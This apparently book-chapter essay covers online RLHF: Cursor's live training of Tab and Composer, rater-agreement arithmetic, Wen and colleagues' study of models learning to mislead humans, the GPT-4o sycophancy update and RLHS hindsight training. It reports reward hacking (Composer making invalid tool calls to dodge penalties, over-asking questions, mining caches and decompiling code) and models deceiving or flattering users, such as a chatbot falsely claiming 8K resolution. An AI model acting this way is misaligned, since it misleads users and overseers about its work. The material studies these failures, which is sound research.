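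Two years earlier, much of the same Google DeepMind team had compared several selection methods in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). Gemini Nano, a small language model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and each method picked two of them for comparison. Picking the pair with the most disagreement worked very well at first but later fell far behind the best method. The researchers suspect that it kept selecting responses already known to be poor.

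The best method was double Thompson sampling. The system picks one of its ten small networks at random and takes the response that network scores highest. It then repeats this with another random draw, and a rater compares the two responses. This concentrates the comparisons on responses that might be the best. The method matched the result of 30,000 random comparisons with about a tenth as many.

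Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the original policy unchanged and used the finished reward model to pick the best of 100 of its responses. In the 2026 study, Asghari and colleagues trained the policy and went back to picking the pair of responses with the most disagreement. That method's weakness may matter less when the policy is improving, since the policy then produces fewer poor responses. Asghari and colleagues also had to add a small positive constant to every reward signal, because performance otherwise collapsed after a certain number of rounds.

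The size of the saving in practice is uncertain. Asghari and colleagues put the gains from earlier selection methods at two to five times, which is hard to reconcile with the team's own tenfold result from 2024. They also project that 1 million labels collected their way would be as effective as 1 billion offline labels. This thousandfold gain deserves little weight, because they extended the offline curve to about 5,000 times the largest number of labels they had tested.

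Dwaracherla and colleagues also simulated their raters, using a reward model fitted to real human choices. When this simulator judged the same pair twice, it gave the same answer only about 62% of the time, so it was at least as inconsistent as most groups of human raters. But its errors were random, and random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, whereas errors from a shortcut that many human raters share do not. Their system also updated its reward model after every 32 choices, and neither study shows how much of the gain would remain if labels arrived weekly.

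One common approach to exploration, called optimism, favours little-tested responses because they might turn out to be good. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing versions of this approach can waste comparisons, and proposes targeting uncertainty about the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. Its guarantee for this method covers a simplified problem with a fixed set of responses and no prompts. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) instead uses past comparisons to estimate where uncertainty is high and gives the policy a bonus for exploring there. Zhang reports consistently better results than strong existing methods across several benchmarks.

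### New responses with old labels

Developers can also train on new responses without buying new labels. PPO does this, whereas direct preference optimisation, in its basic form, uses only the stored pairs. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches and found that training on new responses generally helped, even though the reward model had learned from the same old labels. It helped most when the starting model rarely wrote the best responses. If the starting model already wrote good responses often, stored data could be enough.

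Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation in *The Importance of Online Data*. Direct preference optimisation is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the stored responses cover everything any possible policy might write. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs coverage only of policies near the starting model, because the penalty keeps the policy from moving further away. However, measuring the KL divergence requires new responses from the policy.

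Song and colleagues used this to improve direct preference optimisation. Their version learns preferences from the stored pairs and uses new, unlabelled responses only to limit the KL divergence. On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, it won more often than the original method, and it also stayed closer to the starting model.

Generating new responses takes only computing time, so it is much cheaper than buying new human judgements from a vendor every week. But new responses can't correct a reward model that hasn't been trained on human judgements of similar ones. If the policy changes enough, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured should still occur, because the policies in their experiments also trained on their own new responses.

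## Cursor's coding agent: users' reactions as a reward within hours

A company with a busy product can get fresh human judgements without buying them, because its users react to the newest version of the model all day. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, trains its model on those reactions. The reward comes from what users do, such as keeping or deleting an edit, which researchers call implicit feedback. Users know what they wanted, while InstructGPT's contractors had to guess. A programmer is also often the best-qualified person to judge a change to their own code, though some users are beginners.

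Cursor has used the method on two models, Tab and Composer. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit. Composer is an agent, meaning it works through a task by itself, reading files, running commands and changing code. Cursor measured both sets of results itself, on its own product.

### When Tab should stay silent

Tab runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If it is confident enough, it displays a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. At that rate, it takes about seven minutes for the number of requests to match the number of responses that Ziegler and colleagues' policies wrote in a whole training run. Users' choices can serve directly as the reward, without a reward model.

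Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer will do next. The reward therefore has to teach Tab when to show nothing. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

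0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Suppose a programmer has just started a new line, and there is a 20% chance they would accept Tab's best guess. Showing it earns 0.75 one time in five and loses 0.25 the other four times, an average of −0.05. Showing nothing earns 0, so Tab should show nothing. If the chance were 40%, showing the guess would earn 0.15 on average, so Tab should show it. A reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection sets the threshold at any chosen t.

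GitHub Copilot, a rival product, seems to have handled this with a separate filter. An outside programmer found in 2022 that the filter scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language, and that Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead changed Tab itself to stop it producing weak suggestions. Cursor's real reward also depends on a suggestion's size, presumably because a closing bracket would otherwise get the same reward as a whole function.

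Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. For each suggestion, the training program works out which change to the model's weights would make that suggestion more likely. It moves the weights that way if the reward was positive and the opposite way if it was negative. In symbols, the update follows the average of

reward × ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a when the code is in state s, and ∇ marks the direction of change that raises this probability fastest.

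The average is correct only if the current policy chose the actions. Suppose the old version of Tab made a certain suggestion half the time and the new version makes it a tenth of the time. Data from the old version would give that suggestion five times too much weight. Reweighting could correct this, but the old data would still contain nothing about suggestions that only the new version makes. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

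The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones. If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions (an invented figure), they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

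Developers mostly train coding agents in simulation, on copies of real programming environments. A programmer's computer is fairly easy to copy, but it is much harder to simulate the programmer. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from spring 2026, that the model can also sometimes detect that an environment is fake and behaves differently there.

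*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor also trains its model on real users' reactions. Each cycle starts with the version of the model that people are currently using. The editor records how they respond to the model's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from these sessions and converts the reactions into rewards. The training program then uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.

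The new checkpoint could still be worse in some unexpected way, so Cursor runs it through tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users and the cycle starts again. Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could complete about 33 in the week between two of Meta's deliveries for Llama 2.

Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest. If 10% of responses drew a dissatisfied follow-up before and the change is relative, 9.7% would do so afterwards. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or a margin of error.

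The first two measures are also close to what Cursor was probably rewarding. They show that training moved the model towards its target, but they are weaker evidence that the code improved. An edit can survive because it is good or because nobody has looked at it again. Faster responses might also have put users in a better mood.

### One attempt per request

The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, because Cursor updates the same version that users have just reacted to. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training harder and raise the risk of overoptimisation.

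Staying on-policy, however, leaves much of the hardware idle during live training, Cassano says. In simulation, Cursor avoids this by generating new attempts while it trains on finished ones, and accepts that some of the attempts it trains on come from a slightly older version of the model. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplied much of the infrastructure, guesses that this makes learning a few percent less effective, but that the gain in computing efficiency more than makes up for it. That fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that slightly old responses do little harm.

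Even fresh reactions are a noisy signal. In simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training program can compare each attempt with the group's average. If only one of 16 attempts succeeds, it scores far above the average and the program reinforces it strongly, but if 15 succeed, the program reinforces each only slightly. A real user makes a request once and sees one attempt, so there is no group to compare it with. A complaint might mean that the model did badly, that the task was very hard or that the request was unclear.

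Averaging over many reactions reduces this noise, but slowly. If 80% of edits had persisted before training (another invented figure), Cursor would need about 3,700 edits from each version to distinguish a 2.28% improvement from chance. A single five-hour update presumably yields much less than a 2.28% improvement, and detecting an improvement a tenth as large would take about 100 times as many edits. Live training therefore needs very large batches and suits a product with heavy traffic.

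Live training also can't produce a good model from scratch. People won't use a bad agent, so they won't give it any feedback, and its mistakes would affect customers. Cursor first teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation, then adds the live training, which Dzhulgakov calls "the cherry on top".

### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer learned to exploit the reward in at least two ways. The first involved tool calls, which Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward.

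The arithmetic is the same as when Tab shows no suggestion. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure (Cursor hasn't published the real values). With a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt gets −0.6 on average, while a broken tool call gets 0. Cursor wanted Tab to have an option worth 0, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But a broken tool call wastes the time of a programmer who has asked an agent for help, so Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

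The second hack was harder to recognise because it involved asking clarifying questions, which is often useful. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it didn't write couldn't lower its score, so it learned to ask a question whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage excessive ones, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. The team noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function until the share stabilised. Jackson and colleagues don't say what the new function is.

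They argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and will object, which alerts the developers to the hack.

The evidence for this is thin. The team caught the excessive questions by monitoring the model's behaviour, which is also possible in simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes two hacks in simulated tasks where the model had to rebuild a missing feature. In one, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In the other, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. Automated monitoring tools helped Cursor find both, with no user involved.

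Users also object only to hacks that they notice and dislike. A security flaw can go unnoticed in accepted code for months, and users have little reason to complain about a model that learns to please them. OpenAI had this second problem in 2025 with thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT. Jackson and colleagues are right that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want", but both hacks happened because the reward didn't do so.

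### Longer tasks bring the delay back

In March 2026, users usually reacted within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, because most interactions were short. Jackson and colleagues expected the delay to grow as agents took on longer jobs in the background and users returned every few hours or less often.

Suppose someone gives an agent a task in the late afternoon and looks at the result 16 hours later. On a five-hour cycle, Cursor would have released three newer checkpoints by then, so the reaction would be to an out-of-date version. Cursor could train on it anyway, but Cassano expects to slow the cycle down to match instead. At the time of the podcast, the team was still shortening the cycle to make training stable while it found the right settings, but he said it would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew. This labelling delay has a different cause from those at OpenAI and Meta.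 More raters or a better vendor wouldn't shorten it, because nobody can judge the work before the agent finishes it.

Each user will also react less often. Someone who responds to 20 short edits a day might respond to only two long tasks, so a batch of the same size would take ten times as long to collect.

Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback to be "less frequent but also crisper", because the user will judge a complete outcome. This is plausible, since a programmer may delete a good edit after changing their mind or keep a poor one as a stopgap, whereas a finished feature either does what they asked or doesn't.

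But a clear verdict on the whole task gives little information about its parts. Cursor made this point two months later, when it introduced Composer 2.5. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the final reward is then "a noisy signal for where it went wrong". If one of an agent's hundreds of tool calls is to a tool that doesn't exist, the mistake barely affects the final result, so training barely discourages it. Knox and Stone had to divide the credit for a keypress among a few actions in the previous 0.6 seconds, while a single reaction to Cursor's agent may have to cover a day's work.

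For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at the point of the mistake. If the model calls a missing tool, for example, the training program goes back to that turn and inserts a short hint listing the available tools. With the hint, the model gives a lower probability to the wrong tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. The program then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. Someone or something must first locate the mistake. A call to a missing tool produces an error message, but a poor design decision in the first hour may produce no sign of a problem until the user rejects the result.

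The claim also assumes that the user checks the outcome properly, and checking gets harder as the work gets bigger. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes verification as becoming the biggest bottleneck in software development with AI. A user who skims a large change and accepts it sends a clear signal that may be wrong. Cursor hasn't published a comparison of short and long feedback. If the user checks, its claim is plausible for whether a task succeeded, but not for what the model should do differently.

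### From Composer to Grok

Cursor's agents soon took on longer tasks. In *Introducing Projects* (September 2026), Lindh presented a Cursor feature in which a coordinating agent tracks months of work and delegates tasks to thousands of other agents.

In July Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August (Cursor, 2026). By the end of November the editor had been renamed Grok Build, although *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that it kept the software that runs its agents.

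It is unclear whether Cursor still uses the five-hour cycle. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, that model's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some of them from developers' interactions with agents. But the reinforcement learning it describes used specially built problems, many of them too hard for the best existing models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Neither announcement mentions live training on users' reactions. Cursor said in July that it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release new models of that size, so it may still use the method for those models.

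### Whose reactions count

Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* promises not to train on users' data if they turn on a setting called Privacy Mode. If the setting is off, Cursor may train its models on their code, prompts and actions in the editor. *Privacy Mode Off*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, records that Cursor reworded the promise in June 2026. The new version discloses that model providers may store data from prompts that trigger their abuse detectors, even in Privacy Mode. Cursor's privacy policy, which ConductAtlas also quotes, generally requires a user's explicit agreement before training, and leaving Privacy Mode off presumably counts as agreement.

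Cursor's *Privacy and data* says Privacy Mode is on by default for teams and administrators can stop members from turning it off. The reactions used in training therefore come disproportionately from people with individual accounts. These people probably include more students, hobbyists and freelancers, and fewer engineers working on a large company's private code. Cursor doesn't publish the proportions.

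This could change what Composer learns. Someone building a prototype alone may keep code that a colleague would have sent back in review, and the reward would count it as a success. Users who give up on the product also stop supplying complaints. Jackson and colleagues hope to tailor Composer to particular organisations by training on their interactions, but those organisations would first have to let Cursor use their data. The same bias may affect other developers. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) says the company trains on coding sessions from consumer accounts whose owners allow it, and that separate terms cover its business products.

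Implicit feedback has one advantage for confidentiality. A program can check whether an edit is still there, so no paid reviewer has to read the code to produce the reward, whereas Meta's contractors read users' private chats. But the agent's developer still has to collect and store the code, and others may get hold of it.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that in autumn 2026 an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy records of agent sessions. All the records came from sessions outside Privacy Mode that Cursor was allowed to use for training, and they belonged to fewer than 0.05% of the users without Privacy Mode. A few contained login credentials that Cursor hadn't removed. The attacker used these to reach other company systems and eventually planted a malicious extension in Cursor's marketplace, where up to 5,000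 users may have downloaded it. Cursor cut off Fireworks' access to its data and moved its models to other servers.

Most of the stolen records dated from 2025. A reaction loses much of its value for live training once Cursor has released a few newer checkpoints, but the company had kept these records for at least ten months.

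## Raters who cannot check the answer: a timed experiment and the GPT-4o update

A programmer can check an agent's edit by running the code, but many raters can't check an answer in the time they have, so they judge it partly by how convincing it sounds. Random mistakes in these judgements raise the number of labels needed, by an amount that simple arithmetic can estimate. Mistakes that most raters share are worse, because a policy can learn to cause more of them.

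### What 73% agreement implies

Suppose two raters each choose the better response with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate q is

q = p² + (1 − p)²

which rearranges to

(2p − 1)² = 2q − 1

InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so 2q − 1 is about 0.46. Its square root, 2p − 1, is about 0.68, so p is about 0.84.

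Wrong labels make a difference in quality look smaller than it is. If one policy's responses are better 60% of the time, these raters will prefer them only 57% of the time, so a lead of 10 points over an even split shrinks to about 7. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so measuring the smaller lead equally well takes 1/0.46, or about 2.2, times as many labels as perfect raters would need. The multiple is higher when one policy is far ahead, and exceeds 4 if its responses are better 90% of the time.

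Developers can also show several raters the same comparison and take the majority's choice. The table gives the formula's results for a range of agreement rates.

| Agreement rate | Accuracy of one rater | Labels needed, relative to perfect raters | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 3.8 times | 90% |
| 70% | 82% | 2.5 times | 95% |
| 73% | 84% | 2.2 times | 97% |
| 77% | 87% | 1.9 times | 98% |
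| 86% | 92% | 1.4 times | over 99% |

Published agreement rates cover most of this range and depend heavily on the question. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, agreement, measured slightly differently, ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

Taking the majority of five labels on each comparison is usually a poor way to use labels for training. By the measure in the table, one label from these raters is worth 0.46 of a perfect label, so five labels on five different comparisons are worth 2.3 perfect labels. Five labels on the same comparison are worth only about 0.88. Voting makes more sense for test questions, where each answer has to be right.

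There is some evidence that the arithmetic works. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, raters agreed with one another 72% of the time in the training data. If all errors were independent, the majority vote of three raters should have agreed with a researcher about 78% of the time. It actually agreed 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater.

The formula wrongly assumes that all comparisons are equally difficult. If raters all got the same 46% of comparisons right and guessed at random on the rest, they would still agree 73% of the time, but each would be right only 73% of the time, and a majority vote among any number of them would be no more accurate. The formula also assumes that one response is better, so that disagreement reflects error rather than taste. It also has a second solution, because raters who were wrong 84% of the time would agree as often as raters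 who were right 84% of the time.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The most important assumption is that raters make errors independently. If a shortcut leads every rater to the same wrong choice on 10% of comparisons, and nothing changes on the others, accuracy falls from 84% to 76% but agreement rises from 73% to 76%. A vote of five raters on those comparisons would be unanimous and wrong, and buying more labels would only measure the wrong preference more precisely. This probably happened with the copied summaries of 2019.

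A high agreement rate is therefore ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of contractors who took no screening test and produced no training data. These contractors agreed with one another 77% of the time, more often than the contractors OpenAI had screened. This may be because they were better raters or because they shared more shortcuts.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes where such shortcuts come from. People evaluating model responses trusted fluent, well-organised text and often skimmed it or looked for keywords. They had trouble spotting logical contradictions and sometimes resolved them themselves. These habits are common enough that a second rater would likely share them.

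They also undermine the usual test of whether training worked, which is to ask people whether they prefer the new model. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same pool of raters that trained it. A good result shows only that the policy has learned what those raters reward, which may be the wrong thing.

### Wrong answers under time pressure

To measure the problem, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer but raters can't easily find it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the second, a coding model of the same size wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct if it passed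 every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

The raters were fairly well qualified. The 35 readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per answer with the passage in front of them. The 10 programmers were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had first hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, but dropped 10 from each group during a training phase, for reasons such as blindly agreeing with the model. Raters earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice.

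Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about similar passages, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters with a program. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of the supplied tests. This reward's correlation with human judgements was 0.59, close to the correlation between two people's judgements (0.63).

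The researchers then sampled 250 questions for each task. Correctness barely changed with RLHF, but raters' judgements did.

| | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
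| Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

With the specialised reward, the readers did worse than random guessing. The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The sampling method suggests there were about 100 of these per column. If one person judged each answer, the rises of 18 to 24 points have a standard error of about 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The programming result is the least certain, because there were only 10 programmers. Nine made more errors after RLHF, but the test for a general increase only just reached significance (p = 0.049).

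The raters also put in at least as much effort as before. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The raters' comments suggest how the answers fooled them. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics on the economic benefits of open-access publishing. Programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so raters relied more on running tests. In one example, the program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the supplied tests and the later one only 26.8%. But the later program passed every test its rater wrote, while programs like the earlier one often failed the first test.

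When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, the models answered correctly more often, and raters accepted far fewer of the remaining wrong answers. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### How ordinary was the training?

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard RLHF, with nothing added to encourage deception. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens to fit the reading model's limits. They asked GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% no longer contained the answer. The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, without seeing the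 story.

A policy in that position can only learn to sound right, and the reward model can't distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and argued for it.

They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy on the Chatbot Arena version rose from 49% to 72% during training, though the training curves in their appendix start at 36% and reach 70%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern seems to depend on the particular model or prompts.

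Wen and colleagues told them that the omission was deliberate, since real raters can't read long documents either. This argument has some merit, but the paper doesn't mention it, and a developer would normally treat a reward model that can't see the source text as broken.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study. The people in that study had the passage and still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The experiment is therefore still good evidence that a policy trained to convince a judge who can't check will also convince hurried people who could, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF on reading tasks produces such a policy. The programming result is less affected by these faults, although the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, a limit that may itself have encouraged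 dense code.

Later studies fit this reading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested models on shopping advice and political questions before and after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On the shopping task, all four kinds of misleading language the study tracked became more common, including unverified claims and "paltering" (using true statements to mislead). The increases on the political questions were smaller, about 4% to 10%.

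More time may help people resist being misled, but probably not indefinitely. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants spent a median of 7 minutes per question checking a language model's claims, and could question the model. Many of those who succeeded looked for contradictions in its answers. The study warns that this wouldn't work on a model whose mistakes were consistent with one another. Wen and colleagues saw greater consistency, among other changes, after RLHF.

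### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval can reward a model for misleading people, and they say this has already happened in commercial products, through feedback from users rather than paid raters. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025.

The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how.

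OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The new signal and the other changes to the model had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

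A small shift in weights can be enough for this. Suppose a flattering response loses 1 point on the main reward and gains 2 on the thumbs reward (OpenAI hasn't published the real values). If the main reward has 90% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 10%, flattery loses 0.9 and gains 0.2, so training discourages it. If the weights are 60% and 40%, flattery loses 0.6 and gains 0.8, so training encourages it.

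Before release, OpenAI ran the update through its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results were generally good, but none of the tests that could have blocked the launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users also seemed to like the new model. That test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured what the model had just learned to maximise, a weakness that Ziegler and colleagues had warned about six years earlier.

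OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, dissented. Some said the updated GPT-4o's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, although nobody mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, suggests that the warning was stronger. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Star's reprint, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), also reports that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that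 ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April reward therefore probably worsened a tendency that already existed.

OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the new version. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, less time than Meta waited for one batch of comparisons for Llama 2. Although fast feedback had helped cause the problem, OpenAI was able to end it quickly because it monitored the new version from the start and had an old one to restore.

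OpenAI then said it would treat issues such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, offer some updates to volunteers first and announce even small changes. These measures would probably have caught the April update, but they make the company more reliant on a small group of experienced people, whose judgement doesn't scale as thumbs ratings do.

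The underlying bias isn't confined to OpenAI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings might also reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, so a high rating isn't always a mistake. But a rating given during the conversation can't record regret that comes later.

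### Judging advice after its consequences

OpenAI's first response included a plan to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This conflicts with the need for fresh labels, because if a developer waits a month to learn whether advice worked, the label rates advice from a model that is at least a month old.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the wait by simulating the consequences of a chatbot's advice. They argue that a shopper who rates advice straight after a conversation has to predict whether the purchase will turn out well. The chatbot's words shape that prediction, so the chatbot can get a higher rating by raising expectations instead of giving better advice. In their method, a separate model simulates what the shopper buys and what happens next, and the rater judges the advice after seeing the result. The simulation of the outcome doesn't use the chatbot's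 claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues also prove that seeing further ahead brings a rater's choice closer to the one they would make with complete knowledge of the consequences. If each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, and rewards lie between a minimum and a maximum, the error in comparing two outcomes after N steps is at most

γ^(N+1) × (maximum − minimum) / (1 − γ)

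With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 with 10 steps of hindsight and 0.05 with 50. The proof doesn't cover errors in the simulation itself.

The main experiments used an imaginary shop. A customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and wants the cheapest product that meets it. The chatbot can see the details of three products but the customer can't. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one example, option A has 8K resolution and costs $1,860, option B costs $1,010 but its resolution isn't specified, and option C has 8K resolution and costs $1,438. Buying C scores 1 and buying A scores 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution,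 and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

The chatbots were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and no people took part in their training. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer, judged the service and simulated the outcomes, and it supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. Liang and colleagues call this RLHF, but strictly speaking it is training on AI feedback.

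When PPO trained the smaller chatbot on immediate ratings in simulation, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average score fell to −0.71. Training with hindsight raised the customers' score to 0.18, although the average rating was only 0.41. Customers still scored 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, less accurately. Tests on restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

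Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of the larger chatbot on 200 people, who took about five minutes each. Ten people used each chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios. They chose what to ask and received answers that the chatbot had generated in advance. They rated the service, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, and the study counted a return as regret.

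| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for companies that rely on A/B tests. People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought, so a test of immediate satisfaction would have found almost no difference between them. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, customers' first ratings also did not correlate significantly with how good their purchases were.

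The evidence that the simulated customer behaves like a real one is limited. Liang and colleagues report that its preferences matched those of human majorities in all 10 scenarios they checked, but so small a sample is compatible with a true match rate as low as about 74%.

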